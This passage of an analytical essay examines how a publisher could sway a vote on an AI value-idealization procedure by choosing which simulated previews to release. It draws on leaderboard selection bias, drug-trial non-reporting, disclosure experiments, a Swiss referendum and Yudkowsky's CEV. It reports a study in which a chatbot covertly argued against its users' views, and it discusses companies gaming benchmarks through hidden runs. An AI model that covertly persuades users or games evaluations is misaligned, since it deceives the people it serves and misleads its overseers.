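LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap could easily be chance. That is true, but a company that can pick its best score benefits from chance. The margins were about 20 points either way, and if they are ordinary 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high through luck alone. LMArena estimates a smaller bias, about 11 points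 after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Their paper also reports that simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

LMArena also argued that testing helps companies find their best model, which is what a benchmark is for. A company that picks the best of 27 different models releases that model, so its users get whatever real improvement there was. This defence wouldn't work for previews, because even if a publisher showed voters the best of 27 runs of one procedure, the AI would run the procedure again after the vote and might not repeat that lucky result.

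The rules have changed since, though less than the critics wanted. Singh and colleagues asked the site to ban companies from withdrawing scores and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at once. At first, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* marked a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and the mark stayed until 2,000 new votes came in after release. The site is now called Arena, and its policy as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), marks any score that includes pre-release votes as preliminary until there are enough votes from after release. But companies may still test several versions, get the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. The new votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, but the public still doesn't learn how many versions the company rejected.

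Without that number, outsiders can at least ask how many hidden attempts it would take to undermine a result. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) show how to calculate this for the gap between two models' scores. The table of three attractive previews does the same for a vote, where the case for approval holds with four hidden runs but fails with five. Yang and Chen stress that the answer depends on how alike the hidden versions are, since near-copies give a company fewer real chances to get lucky. In their illustrations, 27 related versions count as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

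Runs of the same simulator could be even more alike. If every run gave the same result, the publisher would gain nothing by choosing the best three of twenty. But the three previews would also give the voter no more evidence than one, and would raise the voter's probability to 0.53 rather than 0.89.

Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model beats the next-ranked one on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different site that ranks models on fixed tests. Even assuming nobody had hidden any results, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support. One of the remaining three would also lose its support if the company had picked its model from as few as three versions.

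### Unpublished drug trials

Medicine has better evidence of what selective publication does, because regulators sometimes see the whole record. Drug companies must register every trial they intend to use in seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a later critique of the evidence for these drugs.

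The review *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that the FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 that it considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, and 11 of the 14 that did conveyed a positive result. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 94% of them, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the full record.

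Missing trials account for only part of that gap. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 trials and found ten negative ones that were published as positive. Their reports left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a more favourable secondary one. A publisher of previews could similarly report a single run's conclusions about poverty and leave out those about punishment, and counting the runs wouldn't reveal the omission.

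US law now requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The median delay from trial completion was 424 days. DeVito and colleagues blamed a lack of enforcement.

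Much of this non-reporting may be neglect. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-government sponsors, and organizations that ran many trials complied far more often than those that ran few. But as in Dye's model, neglect makes deliberate hiding harder to detect, because one more missing result hardly looks suspicious when more than a third of sponsors' overdue results are missing.

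Many clinical trial results are reported late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that, of 1,091 trials, 58% had reported results within two years and 81% within five. Doctors can change their prescriptions when a late result appears, but voters who had ratified a procedure might be unable to withdraw their approval once the AI had acted on it. A publisher could therefore hide an unfavourable run from voters just by releasing it after the vote.

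## Do real people allow for what they are not shown?

A voter who sees the best three of twenty previews should hardly change their mind if they consider the other seventeen. Economists have tested whether people reason this way in experiments where paid students act as senders and receivers. The players usually know exactly how much evidence exists, which makes the task easier than it would be in a real vote.

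### Treating silence as bad news

In the simplest game, the sender has one piece of information and can reveal it or stay silent, but can't lie. The sender earns more when the receiver forms a high opinion, and the receiver earns more when that opinion is accurate. If the unraveling argument holds, the sender gains nothing by staying silent.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing, so senders had good reason to hide bad news.

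Receivers also seem to miss what a partial answer implies. In an experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, the sender could disclose either one attribute or two. Senders with two attributes revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one. But receivers did not become more suspicious. A publisher that previewed a procedure's conclusions about poverty but not those about punishment might therefore face less suspicion than it feared.

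### Choosing the best of fifty

A publisher with a large archive has little need to stay silent, because it can fill the available space with favourable results. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of silence and selection in a single game with 414 undergraduates from Columbia and New York University.

A computer picks a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and tells the sender which. Both urns contain balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds, and in the yellow urn these proportions are reversed. The sender sees some balls drawn at random from the urn and can show the receiver one of them in some versions of the game, or up to three in others. The receiver then estimates the probability that the urn is red. The sender earns more the higher this estimate is, while the receiver is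 paid for accuracy.

The number of balls drawn was 10, 50, or the same as the number the sender could show, and both players knew which. Each student played one version for 30 rounds, changing partners every round. After each round they learned the colour of the urn and saw all the balls drawn.

If senders always show their best balls, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the urn is red:

| Balls drawn | After seeing one A | After seeing three As |
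|---|---|---|
| Only those shown | 82% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 93% |
| 50 | 50% | 53% |

Three As are close to proof of a red urn if the sender had only three balls, but almost no evidence if the sender had fifty, because fifty balls from a yellow urn would also include at least three As 89% of the time.

Receivers partly understood this. When the sender had drawn a single ball and it was an A, their average answer was 82%, which was exactly right. When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, the average fell to 64%, which was still too high. Farina and colleagues also calculated how far receivers should have lowered their answers for evidence that looked equally good, given what senders actually did. Receivers lowered them by between 64% and 80% of that amount.

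The next table shows how far the average answer was above or below the best one, in percentage points:

| What the receiver saw | Sender could show one ball | Sender could show three |
|---|---|---|
| Every ball drawn | +5 | −3 |
| No balls, though the sender could have shown them all | +10 | +15 |
| A full selection from 10 balls | +12 | +5 |
| A full selection from 50 balls | +10 | +11 |

The −3 and the +5 in the last column could be due to chance. The other figures show that receivers were too trusting, and that silence and selection misled them by similar amounts. Selection caused more error overall because it was much more common. Senders who could show every ball held back about a third of the evidence they could have disclosed. Those with 10 or 50 balls to choose from used at least 95% of their slots. A rule that made a publisher fill its three preview slots would therefore have little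 effect if the publisher had many runs to choose from.

Compulsory disclosure might not help much, even when there is only one ball to show or hide. Farina and colleagues measured how well informed receivers were using the correlation between their answers and the colour of the urn, which is 1 if the answers track the colour perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. When they simulated a disclosure rule for the one-ball version, the correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before and rose to only 0.34 if receivers became correct on average.

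One reason for this small gain is that some senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, stayed silent rather than mislead. They showed their best evidence when the urn was red but withheld it when the urn was yellow, although this cost them money. In the version with three slots and fifty balls, these senders made up 17% of the total and earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the 71% who simply showed their best balls. Some people who run previews might also refuse to release a genuine but misleading result, but a publisher that wanted approval would have an incentive to replace them.

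When senders could show three balls, the correlation was 0.59 if they had drawn three, 0.62 if ten, and 0.15 if fifty. Drawing ten didn't lower the correlation because a sender with a yellow urn rarely had three As to show, so a weaker selection revealed the urn. With fifty balls, nearly every sender could show a strong selection. Letting senders show three of the fifty instead of one did not significantly change how well informed receivers were.

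### How many naive voters would a publisher need?

Farina and colleagues can explain the pattern of mistakes by assuming that some receivers are sophisticated and allow fully for what the sender left out, while others are naive and take the evidence they are shown at face value.

That distinction matters in an election because the result depends on how many people cross their threshold for approval, not on their average belief. In the experiment, after seeing a single A chosen from fifty balls, a naive receiver would answer 82% and a sophisticated one at least 50%. The average answer was 64%, so at most about 44% of receivers could have been naive.

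Applying this figure to a ratification vote is speculative, but it suggests how much a publisher could gain. In the example of the best three previews out of twenty, a naive voter ends up 89% sure that the procedure is good and approves it, while a sophisticated voter ends up 31% sure and rejects it. If 44% of voters were naive, the publisher would need just over 6% more of the electorate for a simple majority, which might come from people who would approve the procedure whatever the previews showed. It would still be far short of a two-thirds majority. If 20% were naive, selective previews alone would decide only a fairly close vote.

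Farina and colleagues told every receiver how many balls the sender had, so that receivers could not make mistakes by guessing this number wrong. Voters looking at a campaign website might never think about how many runs the publisher had deleted. They could also overestimate the number, and then an honest publisher would lose support it deserved.

### Does a binding promise make people trust a preview?

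How much the publisher can sway voters with a test it designs itself should depend on commitment. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) tested this in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, where 384 New York University students played a game much like the prosecutor and judge example.

An urn contained two blue balls and one red one, and a computer drew one at random. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, while the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. Before seeing the ball, the sender announced how often they would send each message for each colour. In some versions, this plan was always binding. In others, the sender could secretly revise it after seeing the ball, and the original plan took effect only 80% or 20% of the time, depending on the version. The sender could lie in half of the versions, but in the other half could send only the truth or a blank message,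 which is closer to the position of a publisher who can withhold previews but can't invent them.

Receivers paid attention to whether the announced plan was binding. In the versions without lying, they had to work out from the plan what a blank message meant. When the plan was always binding, they guessed red 56 percentage points more often after a blank message that made red more likely than after one that made blue more likely. When the plan took effect only 20% of the time, the difference was 14 points. People therefore seem able to grasp, at least after some practice, that a test announced in advance deserves more trust.

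Receivers were less good at judging how strong the evidence was. Fréchette and colleagues examined this in an extra version with 70 students, a binding plan and only two messages, "red" and "blue". Receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the evidence made red more likely than not, and 11% of the time when it made red less likely than not. As a group, they were more often too hard to persuade than too easy.

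People varied widely around this average. Most receivers behaved as though they had a personal threshold, and nearly nine in ten followed it in more than 80% of their guesses. About a quarter had a threshold within five percentage points of the correct one. Some of the others demanded far too much evidence and some far too little.

The name of the message also affected receivers' guesses, although they could work out its meaning from the announced plan alone. When the evidence favoured red, receivers guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but only 38% of the time if it was "blue". A preview with the headline "Procedure passes fairness test" might therefore win votes even if the published details showed that most bad procedures pass the same test.

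### What real receivers do to the best strategy

If every receiver reasoned perfectly, the sender's best plan would be to send the favourable message every time the ball was red and half the time when it was blue. The receiver would then guess red two-thirds of the time. Fréchette and colleagues calculated which plan would have worked best against the real receivers in their experiment. Partial disclosure still beat both full disclosure and no information, which is the central prediction of Bayesian persuasion.

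But real receivers made it worthwhile to disclose more. The reported correlations imply that a sender would earn the most by sending the favourable message for about 37% of blue balls if lying were possible, and the blank message for about 21% if it were not. Both figures are below the 50% that theory predicts. This fits the earlier result that a publisher who is unsure of a voter's threshold should offer stronger evidence.

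Many senders were also bad at using their power. When the plan was binding and lying was impossible, their messages were much more informative than theory predicts. The correlation between the ball's colour and a perfect reasoner's guess averaged 0.77, compared with a predicted 0.5. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the difference to "commitment blindness". Some senders acted as though their announced plan had no force and revealed everything, as they would have had to without a binding promise. When the plan took effect 80% of the time, a third of the observed strategies fitted this description. Students playing for $2 may overlook the chance to withhold information, but a professional campaign with the same information probably wouldn't.

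The experiment also supports the idea that cautious voters get better evidence. In another version, with 72 students, Fréchette and colleagues cut the reward for correctly guessing red to 67 cents, so receivers should guess red only if it was at least 75% likely. Senders responded with more informative plans overall.

### What practice changes

The two larger experiments gave people far more practice than a ratification vote would. Farina and colleagues based their main results on the last 15 of 30 rounds, and Fréchette and colleagues on the last 10 of 25. By then, the players had learned the truth after every earlier round.

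In many versions of the urn game, receivers became more sceptical over time, but senders became more selective too. The errors of around ten points persisted in the second half of the session. In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, large differences between receivers also remained after the practice rounds.

Voters would probably go through the process only once, and could not find out before voting whether the procedure was good. They would be more like the players in Jin and colleagues' game who did not get repeated feedback, and who were not suspicious enough when information was withheld. Publishers might get more practice than voters, since a campaign can test its previews on focus groups before releasing them.

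### A referendum with the wrong number

In a real referendum, voters also have party loyalties, personal interests and other sources of information, so it is hard to tell how much any one figure affects the result. The Swiss courts had to consider this question after a vote on the taxation of married couples.

Switzerland taxes spouses jointly. Because tax rates rise with income, many couples pay more than they would if unmarried, an effect known as the marriage penalty. The Christian Democratic People's Party launched a popular initiative to abolish it, and the country voted on 28 February 2016. The government told voters in its official documents that the penalty affected 80,000 two-earner couples.

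Voters rejected the initiative by 50.8% to 49.2%. SwissCommunity's *A clear judgement with unclear consequences* puts the margin at about 55,000 votes. The Swiss Times' *Federal Court has overturned federal vote for the time being* reports that more than two years later, the government admitted that the correct number of couples was around 454,000. The party then challenged the result.

On 10 April 2019, the Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote, the first time a court had overturned a national referendum since the modern Swiss state was founded in 1848. The judges found that the government had violated voters' freedom by giving them incomplete and opaque information. Because the margin was narrow and the error serious, they considered it "possible that the outcome of the ballot could have been different", according to a statement quoted by Swissinfo.

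The margin was small compared with the error. If about 27,500 people had voted yes instead of no, the result would have been a tie. The correction added 374,000 couples, or nearly 750,000 people, and fewer than one in 25 of them would have had to switch. The number who could have been persuaded was smaller than 750,000, since some could not vote or had already worked out their own tax position. Other voters might also have changed their minds on learning that the problem was over five times as common as the government had claimed.

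But many people had a reason to vote no that was unrelated to the number. The initiative would have defined marriage in the constitution as a union between a man and a woman. Opponents argued that this would make it harder to introduce same-sex marriage, according to Swissinfo's *Court decision sparks party debate on same-sex marriage*. The court could say that the correct figure might have changed the result, but it could not rerun the campaign to find out.

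People who had no part in producing the wrong figure also spread it. Before the vote, ILGA-Europe, which campaigns for LGBTI rights, wrote on its page *Switzerland* that "only" 80,000 couples were paying extra, using the official statistic in an argument about same-sex marriage. Campaigners on both sides could spread official previews in the same way, by quoting the same few results.

### Why the court let other votes stand

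The court has been less willing to annul votes that changed the law. Swiss voters narrowly approved a corporate tax reform in 2008, and the Social Democrats later asked the court to annul the result because the government had underestimated the loss of revenue. The Swiss Times reports that the judges refused because the reform was already in force and annulling it would have undermined legal certainty.

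The court also refused to annul the 2022 vote on a pension reform that raised women's retirement age. Errors in official forecasts of the pension system's finances came to light in 2024, after the reform had taken effect.

In the marriage case, voters had said no, so there was no new tax system to undo. In the other two cases, they had said yes, and people and institutions had begun to rely on the result. This suggests that a court would more readily reopen the rejection of a value-idealization procedure than its approval, even though a mistaken approval could do much more harm. Reopening a vote also doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Deloitte's *Switzerland abolishes marriage penalty in historic referendum* describes the individual taxation of spouses that voters approved in a later referendum, after several attempts had failed.

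All three disputes were about errors in official figures. They show that official forecasts can matter enough for a court to doubt a close result, and that correction may come years too late. They are no evidence that selective previews can steer a vote, because the government had not selected true figures to produce a particular result.

A selective preview would be harder to challenge than a wrong number. The Swiss court objected to incomplete information as well as to mistakes, and a similar standard could in principle cover a publisher who withheld unfavourable runs. But the party that challenged the marriage vote could point to a figure that the government had corrected, while someone challenging a selective preview would first have to prove that the missing runs existed.

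### When information changes few votes

Better information often has no visible effect on an election. In the Metaketa experiments, separate research teams told voters how their politicians had performed. The teams coordinated seven randomized trials in six countries and agreed in advance how to combine the results. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence overall that typical nonpartisan campaigns of this kind changed how people voted.

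This is good evidence that accurate leaflets don't always move votes. A publisher's previews could also fail to move votes if people ignored them or had already made up their minds about the organization behind the AI. But voters choosing a politician know the parties, have often lived under the incumbent and may care about many things besides the information in the leaflet. Few voters would have any experience of a value-idealization procedure, and the previews might be almost their only information about it, so the Metaketa results are weak evidence of how they would vote.

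Nonpartisan leaflets are also a weak test of what a determined persuader can do. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A publisher could use such a system to explain its previews and answer each voter's objections. But the experiment tested persuasion by an AI, so it doesn't show how much a publisher would gain just by choosing which results to release.

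How an AI tries to persuade people strongly affects how much their opinions change. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

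The small covert effect is somewhat reassuring about AI assistants that slip arguments into everyday conversation, at least on policies people already have views on. Extending that reassurance to a ratification campaign would be risky, because people would hear about the procedure constantly and many would ask an AI directly what the previews meant. Those conversations would be closer to the open one in the experiment, and the AI might be able to discuss only the runs the publisher had chosen to release.

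## What changes when the preview shows voters their own idealized values?

The judge in the prosecutor's example wants the right verdict both before and after seeing the evidence. Persuasion models likewise assume that evidence changes what people believe but not what they want. A preview of a value-idealization procedure describes what voters would come to want, so it may change their wishes as well as their beliefs. The models also assume that there is one true output to report, that everyone starts with the same beliefs and understands the test, and that someone can forecast the output.

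### Previews that change the voter

Some voters could treat their idealized values as an unknown fact. They want whatever they would want if they understood things better, but they don't yet know what that is. The standard model still works for them. The preview is evidence about what they would want, and their beliefs after the possible previews must average out to the beliefs they held before.

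The preview may simply change other voters' values. If it includes the arguments that moved the simulated people, a reader might end up caring less about privacy or more about animals. The averaging rule doesn't cover changes like these. Knowing that a novel would turn you into an egoist, as it does most of its readers, gives you no reason to become one now, and you might decide not to read it. A publisher could therefore push voters' standards in the same direction with every preview it releases.

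Showing voters their own idealized values can raise the publisher's maximum chance of winning their approval. For a voter with a prior of 0.3 and an approval threshold of 0.5, that maximum is 60%. If reading any preview makes a bad outcome seem less bad and lowers the threshold to 0.4, the maximum rises to 75%. At a threshold of 0.3, the voter always approves without having learned anything about the procedure. These figures extend Kamenica and Gentzkow's bound beyond their model, which assumes that the receiver's preferences are fixed.

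It also becomes unclear whether a preview has harmed anyone. Suppose a voter who would have rejected a procedure reads the preview, adopts the values it describes and votes yes. That vote was a mistake by the voter's old values but correct by the new ones. One way to tell insight from brainwashing is to ask whether the method would have worked with any message. But this test seems too broad, because people become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and hardly anyone calls that brainwashing.

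This gives more power to a publisher who can predict, for example from focus groups, how readers will change.

### The year 2000 as seen from 1800

A preview can also turn voters against a good procedure. Yudkowsky imagined Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was gone, but he thought most of them would still have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He thought such horror was inevitable because things get better.

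Full disclosure helped voters decide better in most of the earlier examples, but here it might lead them to reject a future they would have come to value. A publisher who favoured the procedure would therefore have a respectable reason to leave out the shocking parts. A publisher who opposed it could show only those parts, such as mixed weddings and music videos from the year 2000, without faking any pictures.

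Voters' disgust might, however, be the first sign that a procedure has gone badly wrong. Defenders of a failed procedure would tell voters that they would understand if they were wiser, just as defenders of a sound one would. Yudkowsky's essay gives some support to heeding the disgust. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter between humans, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He also set a higher bar for steering towards a future than for ruling one out, which favours heeding a "no". But that rule was about extrapolated people, so applying it to present-day voters goes beyond what he wrote.

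One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how hard the judgment could be. If an AI followed each infant's own undeveloped wishes, the infants might never grow into anything their parents would recognize as human. A Last Judge would have to look at the "weeping and bereft parents", read the learned moral justification, and decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, but he admitted that he would get at least one of ten such questions wrong.

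An explanation might help voters tell culture shock from a real fault, but only if they could follow it. In one thought experiment, your future self has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can tell you only that this is a bit like happiness, and that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. From that explanation, you can't tell whether it has discovered something valuable or gone wrong.

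The publisher decides how much of the simulated people's reasoning to include. Including it may win voters over by changing their values, while leaving it out may make the conclusions look monstrous. Either choice is defensible. Yudkowsky guessed that a CEV would hurt people by showing them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophy. Revulsion therefore makes it harder to win approval for a good procedure by publishing everything, but it gives a publisher who can choose the scenes more power to win either approval or rejection.

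### Is there one true output?

A fully specified procedure has a definite output, or a definite range of outputs if it involves chance. But "what you would value after ideal reflection" doesn't fully specify a procedure, because somebody has to decide what counts as ideal. Designers could ask people how they want to be idealized, but many people have no settled view, and those who do could be mistaken. If designers instead ask what idealized people would want, they already need a definition of "idealized", like a group that needs the best voting rule in order to vote on which rule is best. Yudkowsky saw this problem and thought you could ask how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, but not if they were wiser.

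Simulated people may endorse the procedure that produced them even if it is a bad one, just as someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point with an imaginary mind called Dave, who approves of any extrapolation that ends in Dave. A rule that the result must endorse the process favours minds like Dave's, even if the person being extrapolated would have hated the idea. If good and bad procedures are equally likely to produce endorsements, a voter who thinks a procedure has a 0.3 probability of being good should still think so after reading a headline that simulated citizens approve of it.

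Whoever sets up the simulation must also choose a starting point, such as a person's values on a calm day or an angry one, or before or after a bereavement. There is no agreed way to choose even which mind to extrapolate. According to *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, there are a vast number of ways to map a human being to another mind, and none is objectively correct.

The post also denies that there is a correct distance to extrapolate. If ten copies of you thought for a thousand years, someone could still ask for a hundred copies or a million years. Yudkowsky, probably without intending to, gave an example of how people might choose a stopping point for the result they expect. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are unusually afraid of ruining the future by mistake. They would recommend extrapolating to a medium distance, which they think is far enough for everyone to have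 accepted Islam.

The order in which simulated people meet new arguments could matter too. Someone who reads the Stoics first may choose different friends, and later different books, from someone who reads them last. Nobody can test this properly on humans, because a person who has read the books once can't read them again for the first time in a different order. Language models offer a rough analogy. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated views had shifted by 54.7%, compared with 24.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model. Reading long political texts shifted Grok 4's views on political questions by 27.2%. These figures show that the material matters, but they are weaker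 evidence that its order does. A simulation built to model people's reflection might also be more stable than a chatbot.

The last choice is whose idealized values to use. Yudkowsky listed alternatives to use if extrapolating actual humanity gave an unacceptable result. They included an idealized generic human, the same human with an initial push towards altruism, and an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people. There is a case for each, and they could easily lead to different futures.

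If each of these four settings has just two defensible options, there are 16 versions of the procedure. Suppose each version independently has a 30% chance of producing an attractive preview. The chance that at least one does is then 99.7%. Real versions would have a lot in common, but even if the 16 were worth only three independent tries, the chance would be 66%. The publisher could pick an attractive version, state all its settings openly and give a good reason for each. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, similarly warned that designers could survey the ethically defensible options and pick whichever seemed most likely to produce the result they wanted.

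In the model of a ratification vote, someone other than the publisher settles the procedure, but the publisher chooses any settings left open. If the AI later uses exactly the version in the preview, voters have seen what they will get, but the publisher has agenda-setting power. Like the setter in the budget example, it could pick its favorite among the versions voters would accept, even if most of them would prefer another. If the AI uses a different version, voters may learn very little from the preview about what they will get.

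The choice of settings matters only where the versions disagree. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the CEV framing and denies that people's various moralities rest on a shared human core. If that is right, disagreement between versions should be common. The versions could still agree on some points. Almost no plausible version of anyone would want to devote the universe to eating bricks, for example, so a publisher gains nothing from its choice of settings on questions like that. On contested questions, the publisher has more power when more than one output is defensible.

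### When the publisher and the voters disagree about the odds

The earlier calculations gave the publisher and the voters the same prior. But value-idealization procedures have no track record, so reasonable people could start with very different beliefs about how they turn out. Alonso and Câmara (2016) studied a sender and a receiver who know that they disagree about the odds but agree on how the experiment works, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, a separate paper from their work on voting.

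In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. Its benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit they expect. The politician gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The bureaucrat therefore expects a benefit of 1.7 and the politician expects only 1.1, so it seems the politician should keep quiet.

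But the politician can do better with a test that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat thinks 2 is five times as likely as 1, and effort rises to 1.83. The politician gives this second result a 90% chance, and so expects average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat gives it a 60% chance and still expects 1.7, as the averaging rule requires.

The same thing can happen in a yes-or-no vote. The following case is an original calculation based on this idea. Suppose a procedure could be good, too harsh or too rigid, and a single voter approves if the probability that it is good is at least 0.5:

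| | Publisher's prior | Voter's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Too harsh | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Too rigid | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The publisher and the voter agree that the procedure is probably bad, but they expect different faults. The publisher offers a preview that reliably shows whether the procedure is too harsh. If the preview shows that it isn't, the voter's probability that the procedure is good rises to 75%, and the voter approves. The publisher expects this to happen 90% of the time, even though the same result would raise its own probability that the procedure is good to only one-third.

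A slightly less thorough preview would work better for the publisher. If it also cleared a third of the procedures that are too harsh, a favourable result would leave the voter just willing to approve. The voter would expect such a result 60% of the time, which is the usual ceiling, but the publisher would expect it 93% of the time. If the publisher is right about the odds, about 93 in every 100 procedures would pass, and only 30 of them would be good. The ceiling limits how often voters expect to be persuaded, but they may actually be persuaded much more often.

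A publisher that has already run private simulations would often know the odds better than voters do. Alonso and Câmara note that their model also fits a receiver who doesn't realize that the sender chose the test with inside information. A more suspicious voter would wonder why the publisher was keen to test for harshness.

Disagreement makes persuasion worthwhile in more situations, though it doesn't give the sender new ways to change the receiver's beliefs. Alonso and Câmara proved that if there are at least three possible states, and the receiver's action depends smoothly on what they expect, the sender can gain from some experiment for almost every pair of priors, under mild conditions on the sender's payoff. This holds even if their interests are directly opposed. With only two states, there are cases where the sender can never gain, whatever the two believe. One person's vote doesn't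 change smoothly, but the yes share of a large electorate might, if voters' thresholds are spread evenly. The theorem would then suggest that a publisher who wants the largest possible yes vote can nearly always find a useful preview.

These results require voters to understand the experiment. If they don't, their misunderstanding could reduce or increase the publisher's power. A voter who thinks simulated people are nonsense will ignore every preview. One who thinks the simulator is never wrong will approve after any favourable preview, even one from a test that every procedure passes.

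### How well can anyone forecast idealized values?

A preview has to be simpler than the procedure it predicts, or the project might as well run the procedure itself. It might model a few thousand people instead of billions, give them a month of reflection instead of centuries, or have them think alone. CEV asks what people would want if they had grown up further together, so a preview that leaves out their influence on one another could miss much of the result.

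A preview based on what simulated people say after a few rounds might also suggest that they have settled down when their behaviour is still changing. When Geng and colleagues had one model try to persuade another, stated views shifted early and then levelled off, but the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

Ethical limits may also make previews less accurate. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be a person, whom the publisher would have no right to create and delete for a campaign. Yudkowsky thought cruder models might still support predictions about humanity as a whole, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. But he worried that avoiding conscious simulations could bias the result on particular questions, such as which simulations count as conscious. A preview might get a question like that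 wrong every time it was run.

An inaccurate simulator is less useful to a publisher if voters know how inaccurate it is. Suppose it gives the right answer 65% of the time, whether the procedure is good or bad. A favourable result then raises a voter's probability that the procedure is good from 0.3 to only 0.44, which is not enough to win approval. A single run would persuade this voter only if the simulator were right at least 70% of the time. But its accuracy would be hard to measure, because there are no idealized people to compare with its predictions.

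Researchers who simulate ordinary people can at least check their results, which depend heavily on the settings. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, tried 252 combinations of settings for imitating 85 survey participants. The settings were the language model, how random its answers were or how much it reasoned, what it was told about each person, and whether it answered the questions together or separately. The correlation between believing that the world is just and preferring one racial group to another was 0.26 among the real participants, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The closest estimate was 0.24, but making that model's answers somewhat more random changed it to −0.18.

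Some of this disagreement reflects the small sample. When Cummins split the participants into two groups, the correlations in the two groups typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations' typical error of 0.26. But results also varied when Cummins tried 66 other ways of running a larger, well-known 2023 study in which a language model imitated survey respondents. The match between simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, and a publisher could try all 66 versions in an afternoon and keep the one it preferred.

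Testing the simulator on ordinary survey answers might not prevent this. Cummins found that settings that did well on one measure of accuracy often did badly on another. Settings that were better at ranking participants by their beliefs even tended to be worse at estimating the correlation between those beliefs. A publisher could therefore truthfully advertise the test on which its preferred settings did best, even if those settings were poor at predicting what voters care about.

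Poor forecasting therefore has no clear overall effect on the publisher's power. Previews have less influence on voters who know about the errors, but the errors also give the publisher more results to choose from, and voters who overrate the simulator are easy to mislead.

### Choosing what to say about a single run

Even if an independent body fixed every setting and allowed only one run, the publisher would still choose how to describe the result. If the run reached 20 important conclusions and the preview had room for five, the publisher could choose from 15,504 possible selections.

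The publisher also chooses how to word the preview. In the comparison between 1800 and 2000, one accurate headline would be that slavery had ended. Yudkowsky also described the change as its opponents might have seen it, with federal law imposing a few people's philosophical opinions on every state instead of letting the whites in each state vote. Both versions report abolition, but they would have won over very different readers.

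Scenes are probably even more powerful. In the infants case, the publisher could show the grieving parents or print the moral argument that persuaded the simulated philosophers. It could also give the average well-being of everyone alive, which might be excellent. Publishing the whole simulation wouldn't avoid this choice, since no voter could read the thoughts of billions of people over centuries. Somebody has to summarize them, and this gives the publisher more power no matter how accurate the simulation is.

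### Changing people's values instead of the previews

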